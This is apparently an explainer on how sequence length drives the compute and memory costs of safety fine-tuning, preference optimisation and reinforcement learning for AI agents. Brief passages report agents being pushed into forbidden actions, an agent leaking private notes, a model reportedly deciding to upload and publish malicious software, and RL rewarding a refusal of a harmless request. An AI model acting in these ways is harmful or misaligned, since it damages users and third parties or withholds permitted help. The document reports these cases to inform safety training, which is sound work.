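# Compute and memory costs of long-context safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

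## Background: how safety training works and what is paid for

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful actions. It follows pretraining, the far larger stage in which the model learns to predict text. In both stages, a computer runs examples through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the wanted output more probable. The compute and memory needed for an example depend heavily on its length. The examples that matter for safety have been getting longer because language models now work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps, call software tools and act on the results, so a harmful act may come at the end of a long history.

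### A short and a long safety example

In the classic safety training example, a user asks for something dangerous and the model declines. The request and response together usually total a few hundred tokens (words or fragments of words) at most. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), models that had learned a fixed refusal declined in about 17 words on average. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), the median outright refusal was 48 characters long, compared with 2,787 for a full answer.

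Agent runs are far longer. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for training agents, reports that a software-repair task takes 30 to 50 turns, where a turn is one action by the model plus the reply it gets. *RePolicy* (2026) reports that agent records in ATBench, a safety test set, average 9 turns and 3,950 tokens. At that rate, 30 to 50 turns would take roughly 13,000 to 22,000 tokens, and an agent that opens whole source files will use more.

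The unsafe action often comes late in such a run. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to push tool-using agents towards forbidden actions. Of 16 runs that ended in a forbidden action, none failed in the first four turns, half had failed by turn 11, and the last failed at turn 19. The sample is small, and late failures are likely by design because the simulated users escalate gradually. Some failures do come immediately. GPT-4o carried out the forbidden action in 5% of conversations limited to one turn, compared with 22% of full-length conversations.

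Late failures can also happen without an adversary. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 agent records, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody attacks the agent. In one illustration, a user asks an agent to reschedule a meeting, and the agent skips the check on the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong contact. Most of the records are synthetic, with errors that the team planted, so they show what such failures look like but are little evidence of how common they are. In a much longer run of 1,881 actions, which Anthropic described in September 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 settled within the first 70 actions on uploading malicious software and published it around action 1,400.

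*Agent MechSuits* (2026) separates two problems because whether an action is harmful can depend on what happened earlier. In the single-turn problem, the record consists of one input and one output, and a grader can judge the output alone. In the agent problem, the record is a chain of actions and observations, and a step that looks benign may do damage in combination with later ones. For example, sending an email is harmless in itself, but it can be a breach depending on the steps before it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) also points out that harm from a chatbot has to pass through a user, while an agent can do the harm directly.

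Long and short training examples can teach the same behavior. *LongSafety* (2024) trained models on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens and also built a short version with the same questions and responses but without the long context. Nearly all the extra tokens in the long version are context that the model must process before it responds.

Some evidence suggests that the history affects the decision. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave image-reading models harmful requests with and without tools such as zooming. When a model had refused a request without tools, it almost always refused again if it had tools but called none, and it complied more often with each additional call. The models chose how many calls to make, so the pattern alone does not prove that length is the cause.

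### How a model processes text and learns from it

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input. Software cuts the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list passes through a series of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises it in two steps. In the first step, called attention, the layer compares each token with every earlier token, scores how relevant each earlier one is, and blends in their information in proportion to the scores. The second step processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next.

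Attention carries information from earlier text to later text. If a user says at turn 3 that a report must stay inside the company, attention lets that instruction influence an email at turn 40. Attention also compares each token with every earlier token, so the computation it requires grows faster than the length of the text.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers. When the text already exists, the computer can process all its tokens at the same time. In training, it then calculates a loss, a number that measures how far the output fell short of the target. The backward pass works through the layers in reverse to find, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

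The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, so the computer has to store them in what engineers call activation memory. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats this memory as a fixed amount per token, larger for models with more or wider layers. Activation memory therefore grows in proportion to sequence length, unless engineers use one of several techniques to reduce it.

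By contrast, a model writes new text one token at a time, because it must append each token to the text before it can compute the next. A response of a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand steps in a row. More hardware can produce many responses at once or shorten each step, but Besta and colleagues stress that it cannot remove the dependence of each token on the ones before it within a single response.

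### What a GPU limits

Nearly all of this work is done on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel.

When a model processes text that already exists, its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. The chip fetches a block of weights once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic units stay busy.

GPU memory has to hold the model's weights and either the intermediate results of training or, during generation, the stored record of earlier tokens. If a sequence needs more memory than is available, the program stops with an error rather than just running slowly, and engineers have to spread the sequence over several GPUs or recompute some results instead of storing them.

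Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the calculating units, is the main limit on generation speed. For each new token, the chip must fetch the model's weights again and does very little arithmetic with them. The weights take up about 15 gigabytes for Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models that Gao and colleagues trained. Generating many responses together helps because they share each fetch, but each response also needs its own memory.

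Two Nvidia chips show how far these properties can come apart:

| | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 989.5 | 148 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4 |

Gao and colleagues compared groups of H800 and H20 chips at roughly equal total price. The H800s were faster on a game with many turns, where the model repeatedly processes new observations on top of a growing history. The H20s were faster on mathematics problems with few turns and long written reasoning. Agent training can therefore be limited by either compute or memory bandwidth, depending on the task.

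### Three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with the responses the developer wants, so the model doesn't generate any text during training. The GPU runs each prompt and response through a forward pass, the loss measures how improbable the response is under the model, and the update makes it more probable. For example, *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) paired every harmful query with a refusal drawn at random from 20 templates, such as "I can't assist with that," to keep the model from fixing on one phrase. The training set also included two harmless queries for each harmful one, because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything.

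Preference optimisation trains on a pair of responses instead of a single target. *TRACE* (2026), for instance, pairs each harmful request with a preferred safe response and a rejected one. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), computes the probability of each response under the model in training and under a frozen copy of it. It then updates the model to increase the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, measured against the same ratio under the frozen copy.

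Besta and colleagues find that DPO's hardware demands are close to SFT's, because the response pairs already exist and the model doesn't have to generate responses during training. DPO still uses two models and two responses per example, and the usual implementation runs a long history through each model twice, once with each response. The bigger limitation is that the model learns only from responses already in the dataset, so DPO cannot reveal the model's characteristic mistakes on long tasks if they are missing from the pairs.

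In reinforcement learning (RL), the model is given only a task and generates its own training material by attempting it. The complete attempt, including all turns, tool calls and tool outputs, is called an episode, and its record is called a trajectory. A program or a second model scores the episode, and the score determines whether the update makes the model's choices more or less probable.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, used RL to teach small models safe tool use. For every task the model produced four episodes. A judge, itself a language model, compared them two at a time and awarded 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie. One task asked for a summary of recent research on sound-wave therapy:

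| What the model did | Points |
|---|---|
| Found a research file with its tools, read it and summarised it | 2.5 |
| Refused, citing medical risk | 2 |
| Answered in general terms from memory | 1 |
| Listed frequency ranges from memory | 0.5 |

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each score with the average of its group, here 1.5. If we ignore the smaller terms for correct format and brevity, training makes the first two episodes more probable and the other two less probable. The refusal becomes more probable even though the request was harmless. Scores of this kind only rank the attempts the model happened to make.

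The judge sees whole episodes so that it can tell an early refusal from a late abort. An agent that follows a planted instruction, opens a sensitive page and then stops may reach the same outcome as one that refused at the start, but it has behaved worse. In a separate test, the Qwen2.5-7B model refused 87% of harmful tasks with a judge that compared episodes, up from 79% with one that scored each episode in isolation. This result comes from one small model, but it is consistent with the argument.

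Agarwal and colleagues trained the model only on the tokens it had written itself. They masked out the tool outputs because the model should learn to act on them rather than imitate them. Masking does not shorten the sequence, so the tool outputs still pass through every layer and take up memory. The team also capped episodes at 20 turns and responses at 5,000 tokens, which is much shorter than a long software task.

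### Four costs and three ways to budget

Long examples raise four costs. The first is computation per token in the forward and backward passes, which grows with sequence length because of attention. The second is memory per sequence, which determines whether an example fits on the available hardware. SFT and preference optimisation incur only these two during training, but someone has to produce the long examples first, often by running an agent.

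RL adds the time to generate an episode, during which the model writes one token at a time and waits between turns while a tool runs or a web page loads. The fourth measure is the number of graded episodes per GPU-hour (one GPU in use for one hour). In the simplest form of RL, each episode yields a single score, whether it is a one-sentence refusal or forty turns of work on a code base.

How large a safety dataset looks depends on whether its developer measures it in examples, tokens or GPU-hours. Researchers who work with short data tend to count examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports results for sets of 256 to 2,048 examples, and with only 256, a Llama-3.1-8B model complied with no more than 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test. But a thousand examples contain 300,000 tokens if each is 300 tokens long, and 30 million if each is 30,000 tokens long.

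Data mixtures have the same problem. *LongSafety* mixed general long-document data with safety data in a 1:1 ratio. If that ratio counts examples and the safety examples are short chat exchanges, they supply only a small fraction of the tokens.

Token counts are the better guide for SFT and preference optimisation. Unlike GPU-hours, though, they don't reflect the extra compute that each token needs in a longer sequence, or the time a GPU spends idle during an episode while a tool runs.

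## How computation grows with sequence length

The extra computation per token in a longer sequence depends on the model. A dense transformer, the standard design, uses every weight to process each token, and every layer attends to all earlier tokens. A two-term formula gives a good estimate of its computation.

### The cost of one token

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, where one multiplication or one addition counts as one operation. In the forward pass, the GPU multiplies each weight by one number belonging to the token and adds the product to a running sum. This takes two operations per weight, so a model with N weights, also called parameters, uses 2N operations per token.

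The backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. For each block of weights, the GPU calculates how the loss changes with the weights and how it changes with the block's inputs. The layer below needs the second result. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that each calculation takes as many operations as the forward multiplication. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, however long the sequence is.

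Attention adds operations that involve no weights. In each layer the model represents every token by a query, a key and a value, each a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the layer. To score how relevant an earlier token is, the GPU multiplies the new token's query by the earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the products, which takes 2d operations. Blending in the earlier token's value takes another 2d. Each pair of tokens requires 4d operations in the forward pass and 12d including the backward pass.

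In a sequence of s tokens, the last token attends to all s and the first only to itself, so the average is about s/2. Over L layers this comes to 6·L·d·s operations per token, and the whole formula is:

operations per training token ≈ 6N + 6·L·d·s

*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a code-generation model, derives the formula this way. The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who put the forward pass at 2N + 2·L·d·s and the backward pass at about twice that. They dropped the attention term from their estimates because it was small for sequences of 1,024 tokens, the length they mostly trained on. The shortened rule of six operations per parameter per token became the standard estimate.

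Some published formulas have 12 where this one has 6. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) attributes the difference to the causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later tokens and so rules out half of all pairs. Kaplan's count assumes software that skips these pairs, while other counts include them. *LongLoRA* (2023) profiled Llama2-7B and found that attention took 24.5% of all operations at 8,192 tokens and 72.2% at 65,536, which fits the formula with 12. If the masked pairs were not counted, the shares would be about 14% and 57%.

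Even with good software, skipping half the pairs saves less than half the time. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) measured FlashAttention-4, a recent attention program, at 1,508 trillion operations per second without the mask and 1,187 trillion with it. If the masked figure counts only operations on the permitted pairs, as is usual, the mask shortens the forward pass by about 36%.

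### A model with 8 billion parameters

Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Its parameters account for 48 billion operations per training token at every length. Attention adds about 0.79 million operations per token for each token of sequence length:

| Sequence length (tokens) | Attention, billion operations per token | Total, billion operations per token | Attention's share | Whole sequence, trillion operations |
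|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.2 | 48.2 | 0.5% | 14 |
| 4,096 | 3.2 | 51.2 | 6% | 210 |
| 32,768 | 25.8 | 73.8 | 35% | 2,420 |
| 131,072 | 103.1 | 151.1 | 68% | 19,800 |
| 1,048,576 | 824.6 | 872.6 | 94% | 915,000 |

The attention and parameter terms are equal when s = N/(L·d), which is about 61,000 tokens for this model. Attention requires about half as much computation as the parameter term at 32,768 tokens, and about twice as much at 131,072.

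The computation for attention grows with the square of sequence length, so doubling the sequence quadruples it. For short sequences, attention accounts for little of the total computation, which grows almost in proportion to length. Doubling a sequence from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens multiplies the total by 2.06, while doubling from 131,072 to 262,144 multiplies it by about 3.4. A 30,000-token safety example takes about 150 times as much computation as a 300-token one, whereas purely quadratic growth would make it 10,000 times as much.

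The old rule of 6N per token remains in use partly because developers do most of their training on short sequences. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) notes that they commonly adapt a model to long contexts with a small number of long-sequence tokens at the end of training, so the computation that depends on length can stay a small share of the total. The rule would badly underestimate the computation needed to train mainly on very long agent records.

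### Where attention overtakes the parameters in other models

In dense models the number of parameters grows roughly with L·d², so the crossover length N/(L·d) grows with the width. For Kaplan's model shape, the crossover is at about 12 times the width. How To Scale Your Model gives 8 times the width for a more recent shape, but it counts the masked half of attention, and skipping that half raises the crossover to 16 times. How To Scale Your Model concludes that quadratic attention is not a huge obstacle to long-context training of large models.

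Llama 3 405B, with 126 layers and a width of 16,384, reaches the crossover at about 196,000 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, its attention computation is about two thirds of its parameter computation, whereas in the 8-billion-parameter model it is more than double. Attention dominates in the larger model too at a million tokens, where *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) calculates that a forward pass takes 8.1 × 10¹⁷ operations for the parameters and 4.1 × 10¹⁸ for attention. The pass took 77 seconds on 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs, each performing about 500 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one training step on a single 131,072-token example would take the 8-billion-parameter model about 40 GPU-seconds, if the example fitted in memory.

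*Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023) makes a similar comparison for a model with 170 billion parameters. Making the context 3,072 times longer multiplies the compute needed to train on the same data by 163. That calculation includes the masked pairs, and leaving them out would lower the factor to about 84.

Many current models, however, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Only these active weights count towards N, so the parameter term shrinks while the attention term stays the same, and attention becomes significant at shorter sequence lengths. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but activates only about 3.3 billion per token. With 48 layers and an attention width of 4,096, its crossover is at about 17,000 tokens, well below that of the 8-billion-parameter dense model.

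In *NSP*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show the effect in a training batch for a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model of this size. Sequences shorter than 16,000 tokens held 62% of the batch's tokens but accounted for about 13% of its computation. The trainer packed many sequences together and used a mask to keep tokens from attending to other sequences. Packing doesn't increase the computation for short examples, because s in the formula is the length of each example, not the batch.

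### How the training method multiplies the cost

The formula covers one forward and one backward pass, the minimum for SFT. If one forward pass over the sequence counts as one unit, the backward pass counts as two, and SFT costs three. Other methods run more passes over the same long history:

| Training step | Units | Relative to plain SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | 1 |
| SFT with full recomputation | 4 | 1.3 |
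| DPO, history processed separately for each response | 8 | 2.7 |
| DPO, history shared between responses | about 4 | 1.3 |
| RL, one episode, fewest passes | 4 | 1.3 |
| RL, one episode, with extra probability passes | 6 | 2 |
| RL, group of four episodes | 16 to 24 | 5.3 to 8 |

Recomputation saves memory by discarding most intermediate results of the forward pass and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. Doing this for every layer adds the equivalent of one more forward pass, or a third more computation. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, measured 30% to 40% more running time, close to that estimate. The choice of what to recompute matters more for long sequences, because attention is then one of the most compute-intensive parts. Wang and colleagues designed their system to avoid recomputing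 attention where memory allows.

For each pair of responses, DPO uses eight units of compute: three per response for the model being trained and one per response for the frozen reference model. The developer can calculate the reference probabilities once and store them, which reduces the total to six units per pair on every later pass over the data.

When the history is long and the responses are short, most of this work is duplicated. A special mask can avoid this by letting both responses attend to one copy of the history but not to each other. *Long-Context Attention Benchmark* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested which attention programs support such a mask. FlexAttention and FlashMask did, but the faster and more common FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3 did not, so teams using either of those at the time had to switch programs to share the history.

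RL starts with generation, during which the GPU stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so it doesn't have to reprocess them for every new token. The attention computation for each new token still grows with the number of tokens before it (*xLSTM Scaling Laws*, 2025). Generating an episode takes the same total number of operations as one forward pass over it, but takes much longer because the operations run one token at a time.

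The RL update then needs the probability the model gave each token when generating it. Some systems run a separate forward pass to get these probabilities. Meta's system for *CWM* saved them during generation instead. Many RL methods also penalise the model for drifting from a frozen reference model, which requires another forward pass. *CWM*'s loss has no such penalty, so its count is the minimum, one unit for generation plus three for the update.

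Group sampling multiplies all of this computation by the number of episodes in the group. A judge model adds more, depending on its size. In the tool-safety training by Agarwal and colleagues, the judge made six pairwise comparisons for a group of four episodes, so it processed each episode three times.

Episodes in a group begin with the same prompt. *HARTS* (2026) describes an RL training system that processes this shared beginning once and then branches into separate episodes. This could save a great deal of computation if a safety task consists of a long document followed by a short decision, but it saves much less if the episodes diverge on the first turn and then run for 40 more.

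### What FlashAttention changes

In standard attention, the GPU computes a score for every pair of tokens and writes the resulting grid to its main memory. It reads the grid back to turn the scores into proportions, writes those out, and reads them again to compute a weighted average of the values. For long sequences the grid is very large, and the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data.

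*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reorganised the calculation so that the GPU never writes the grid of scores to main memory. The GPU loads a small block of queries, keys and values into fast on-chip memory, computes the scores for that block, and adds the result to a partial answer. It also keeps the largest score so far and a running total for each query. When a later block contains a larger score, the GPU rescales the partial answer. The result is the same as in standard attention, apart from rounding.

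The backward pass needs the scores again, and FlashAttention recomputes them from the queries and keys. Dao and colleagues measured the effect on a medium-sized GPT-2 model with sequences of 1,024 tokens:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Running time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but ran almost six times as fast. It also reduced the extra memory that attention needs from quadratic to linear in sequence length, which is a large part of why long-context training is possible. But every permitted pair of tokens still requires arithmetic, so the attention term still grows quadratically.

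6·L·d·s is slightly too low for training with FlashAttention. The forward pass contains two large multiplications per layer. The backward pass contains four, plus one to recompute the scores (Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev, 2026, *FLAMIA*). That makes seven instead of the six in the formula. If the trainer also recomputes whole layers to save memory, the total rises to nine.

More recent work speeds up each operation by using less precise numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Velikonivtsev and colleagues used 8-bit numbers for attention in training and got a speedup of 1.10 to 1.40 times on a B200 chip. The speedup was less than twofold partly because faster multiplication doesn't shorten other steps, such as converting the numbers and computing the 16,384 exponentials that turn scores into proportions in each block of 128 by 128 tokens.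 Doubling the length of a very long sequence cancels a gain of this size.

### Sparse and hybrid attention

Reducing the number of operations requires a different model architecture. The attention term applies to models in which every token attends to all earlier tokens in every layer. Developers have limited which earlier tokens each token attends to, and have used full attention in only some layers.

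Hybrid models use full attention in a minority of layers. In the others, a token may attend only to a window of recent tokens, or the layer may use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. *UNREAL* (2026) counts only the full-attention layers in the attention term, because the cost of linear layers does not grow with position.

If the 8-billion-parameter Llama kept full attention in only 8 of its 32 layers and used linear attention in the rest, its crossover would move from 61,000 to about 244,000 tokens. Computation would still grow quadratically, but at a quarter of the rate. Computation per token would fall by about half at 131,072 tokens, from 151 to 74 billion operations, but by less than 1% at 300 tokens. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026), which converts existing models by replacing 75% of their attention layers, likewise notes that the advantage appears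 only with long inputs or outputs.

Sparse attention limits the number of earlier tokens that each token attends to. In DeepSeek's models, a component called an indexer, which takes little compute, scores the earlier text, and attention then uses only the highest-scoring entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 41 layers with access to the whole context. Of these, 21 select 512 entries in this way, and the other 20 read a version compressed at a ratio of 128 to 1, which is 1,024 entries for a context of 131,072 tokens. Computation still grows with length, because the indexer has to scan the context and the compressed version gets longer, but it grows much more slowly than with full attention.

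*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per generated token as its predecessor, V3.2, and V4-Flash needs 10%. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the reduction relative to a fully dense model would be larger. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that going from 4,000 to one million tokens of context increases the computation per generated token by only a quarter. In the dense 8-billion-parameter Llama, the same change would increase it about 31-fold. DeepSeek weights its operation counts by number precision, counting a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, so part of the reduction relative to older models comes from lower precision rather than fewer operations.

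V4.1-Flash also has a smaller parameter term when it reads existing text, because it activates 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when generating. This nearly halves the compute needed to read tool outputs during an RL episode.

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes hybrid models with only a few attention layers. The smallest, Nemotron 3 Nano, generated text 3.3 times as fast as Qwen3-30B-A3B with inputs of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 16,000. NVIDIA presents this speed as a significant advantage for generating RL episodes. The comparison is between whole models, so the attention design may not explain all of the speedup. NVIDIA fine-tuned Nano on sequences of 256,000 tokens, but its long-context RL task used inputs of at most 32,000 tokens.

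The DeepSeek and NVIDIA figures are for inference, or running a model without training it. They also apply to the generation stage of RL, but the update requires a backward pass through the sparse attention as well. Bu and colleagues examined five block-sparse attention programs and found that only three supported a backward pass. Two of those three didn't support a common memory-saving form of attention in which several queries share keys and values, and the third was slow and used a lot of memory. A developer with its own software can overcome these limits, as DeepSeek did when it trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start, on sequences of 64,000 tokens. For fine-tuning, *LongLoRA* reports an older measurement in which restricting attention to groups of nearby tokens during training reduced the hours for a run at 65,536 tokens to 56.6% of what the same method took with full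 attention.

Attention methods that use less compute may also lose information. *CWM* restricts attention in many of its layers and scored 69.7 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. Qwen3-32B, which uses full attention throughout, scored 85.6. The two models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The risk for safety training is that a model overlooks an instruction from much earlier in the history.

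A team that does only safety fine-tuning usually has to use the model's existing attention design. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 as models that keep full attention in a minority of layers, and notes that pretraining fixes the number and placement of those layers. A dense model can be converted afterwards, but this requires another long training run. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* first trains the new layers to imitate the old ones, then has the converted model generate text and learn from the original, starting with short outputs and doubling their length each time progress stalls.

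## What fills GPU memory when sequences are long

With ordinary software, a training step for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on a 131,072-token example doesn't fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Part of the memory the step needs depends only on the model, and the rest grows with the number of tokens.

### Weights, gradients and optimiser states

Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic Long Sequence Training*, break down the part that depends on the model. In their recipe, which is a common one, each parameter takes 18 bytes:

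| | Bytes per parameter | Gigabytes for 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (16-bit) | 2 | 16 |
| Second copy of the weights (32-bit) | 4 | 32 |
| Gradients | 4 | 32 |
| Optimiser states | 8 | 64 |
| Total | 18 | 144 |

The backward pass computes one gradient per weight, and the optimiser uses these gradients to update the weights. For each weight, the optimiser keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It applies the updates to the 32-bit copy of the weights because rounding to 16 bits would erase many small changes.

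The total of 144 GB is nearly twice the memory of an 80 GB H100, before the GPU has processed any text. Developers usually spread it over several GPUs, each of which fetches the weights it lacks when it needs them. With eight GPUs, each holds 18 GB. Developers can also keep the optimiser states in the computer's main (CPU) memory, which is larger and cheaper but slow for the GPU to reach.

Mixture-of-experts models need much more of this memory than their computation would suggest. All the experts have to be in memory with their gradients and optimiser states, although each token uses only a few of them (NVIDIA, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, 2026). DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters per token. At 18 bytes each, all the parameters would take about 12.3 terabytes, the memory of more than 150 H100s.

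### What grows with the number of tokens

In standard attention, the largest of the intermediate results that the GPU keeps for the backward pass are the scores for pairs of tokens. Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and every head has its own grid of scores. For a sequence of s tokens in a layer with width d and h heads, the formula that Bu and colleagues use for the attention step comes to:

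attention memory per layer ≈ 13·s·d + 5·h·s² bytes

The second term is the memory for the attention scores. Llama 8B has 32 heads, so the scores take 2.7 GB in each of its 32 layers at 4,096 tokens and 172 GB per layer at 32,768 tokens.

FlashAttention never stores the grid, which removes the second term. All the remaining activations grow in proportion to s. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StreamBP*, list what a layer still has to keep: the queries, keys and values, the output of attention, and the results of the step that processes each token separately, known as the MLP. In Llama 8B these add up to about 43,000 numbers per token and layer, most of them from the MLP. At two bytes each, the memory for L layers is:

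activations with FlashAttention ≈ 21·s·d·L bytes

The factor of 21 is specific to this model's proportions, and it is a minimum, since real software keeps some further results.

Full recomputation, also called activation checkpointing, reduces this to the input of each layer, one list of d numbers per token:

activations with full checkpointing ≈ 2·s·d·L bytes

The last item is the logits, the scores that the model computes for every entry in its vocabulary before turning them into probabilities. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so each token produces 128,256 logits. Bekman and colleagues calculate that one 32-bit copy takes 7.65 GiB for a sequence of 16,000 tokens (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB). The formulas give these totals for Llama 8B, in gigabytes:

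| Sequence length (tokens) | Attention scores, if stored | Other activations | Checkpoints only | One copy of the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 4,096 | 86 | 11 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 32,768 | 5,500 | 90 | 8.6 | 17 |
| 131,072 | 88,000 | 361 | 34 | 67 |

A short safety example uses so little memory that its length hardly matters. With FlashAttention and activation checkpointing, the logits take more memory than the checkpoints of all 32 layers combined.

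Luo and colleagues confirmed this with a memory profiler. They trained Qwen3-4B with checkpointing on sequences of 8,192 tokens and excluded optimiser states from the measurement. Weights and gradients took 16 GB, and intermediate results added about 14 GB at the peak. The peak came at the end of the forward pass, when memory held the checkpoints, two copies of the logits at different precisions, and their gradient. With Qwen's vocabulary of about 152,000 entries, the logits and their gradient account for about 12 of the 14 GB.

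Apart from the scores, all of this memory is proportional to the number of tokens, so a hundred 300-token examples processed together need as much as one 30,000-token example. But a trainer can process the short examples one at a time and add up their gradients, so it only needs enough memory for one of them. The long example can't be split as easily, because later tokens attend to earlier ones. Training on long examples therefore requires a minimum amount of GPU memory, while memory has little effect on the cost of training on short ones.

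### Where ordinary set-ups stop

Without FlashAttention, memory runs out at relatively short sequence lengths. Bu and colleagues tested two versions of attention on an 80 GB H100: a plain step-by-step implementation and PyTorch's built-in function with a full mask. Both handled up to about 16,000 tokens in the forward pass and 8,000 in the backward pass. The test ran a single attention operation with 64 heads and had no other part of a model in memory.

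Luo and colleagues measured the longest sequence that a whole training step could handle on one 80 GB A800. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, in tokens:

| Training | No checkpointing | Checkpointing | StreamBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all weights | 3,400 | 15,700 | 72,000 |
| SFT, LoRA | 5,100 | 30,600 | 142,400 |
| DPO, LoRA | 2,500 | 25,500 | 60,900 |
| GRPO, LoRA | 700 | 9,500 | 16,500 |

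LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. StreamBP, the team's own method, processes the sequence in pieces. The setup in the first row must use fewer than 18 bytes per parameter, since 18 would require 144 GB, which would not fit on this GPU.

The limit for GRPO is much lower because its loss uses logits for every response in the group, from up to three versions of the model. This matters for agent safety because, with LoRA and checkpointing, SFT and DPO on a software-repair run of 13,000 to 22,000 tokens fit on one GPU, but a GRPO update does not.

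Bekman and colleagues started from a stronger set-up for Llama 8B, which used Hugging Face's open-source library with FlashAttention-2 and checkpointing, split the weights across the available GPUs, and kept optimiser states in CPU memory. It still ran out of memory above 32,000 tokens.

The maximum sequence length was 32,000 tokens with 1, 8 or 32 H100s. Each GPU in this arrangement works on its own sequence, so adding GPUs allows more sequences per step but not longer ones. Luo and colleagues found a small gain when they spread the gradients and optimiser states of Qwen3-8B over more GPUs. Going from three GPUs to eight raised the maximum from 18,600 to 23,700 tokens, because each GPU held a smaller share of the gradients and optimiser states.

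### Recomputing activations

Most developers try checkpointing first. At 32,768 tokens, it cuts the stored activations of Llama 8B from 90 GB to 8.6 GB, plus about 3 GB for the layer the GPU is recomputing. Recomputation can add less than the theoretical one-third to the running time. Luo and colleagues measured a 25% increase, from 2.0 to 2.5 seconds, for Qwen3-4B at 6,000 tokens.

Wang and colleagues report that saving the attention outputs and recomputing only the rest more than doubles a layer's activation memory, so teams often recompute everything. Wang and colleagues' system saves attention outputs for the longest sequences in a batch and recomputes them for the short ones. The memory an attention output takes is proportional to sequence length, but the work of recomputing it grows with the square of the length, so each saved byte avoids more work in a long sequence. In a representative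 training step, storing a quarter more activation data avoided about two thirds of the recomputation overhead.

### Tiling the loss and the MLP

Tiling means computing a result in pieces so that the whole is never in memory at once. It works well for the logits because each position contributes to the SFT loss independently. The GPU computes the logits for one piece of the sequence, adds their gradients to a running sum and deletes the logits before starting the next piece. Bekman and colleagues divided the logits of a 16,000-token sequence into about eight pieces of 1 GiB, which reduced peak memory from 50 to 36 GiB without changing the amount of arithmetic.

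DPO's loss applies a nonlinear function to the total for the whole response, so it isn't a simple sum over positions. Luo and colleagues show that tiling still works, because the DPO gradient is the sum of the gradients at each position multiplied by a single number that depends on the total. The GPU can add up the total and the gradients piece by piece, then multiply at the end to get the exact gradient.

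In a long safety example, only the response has targets, so the software can save memory by computing logits for those few hundred positions and not for the history. It can't skip the history's activations in the same way, because the gradient flows from the response back through the keys and values of every earlier token.

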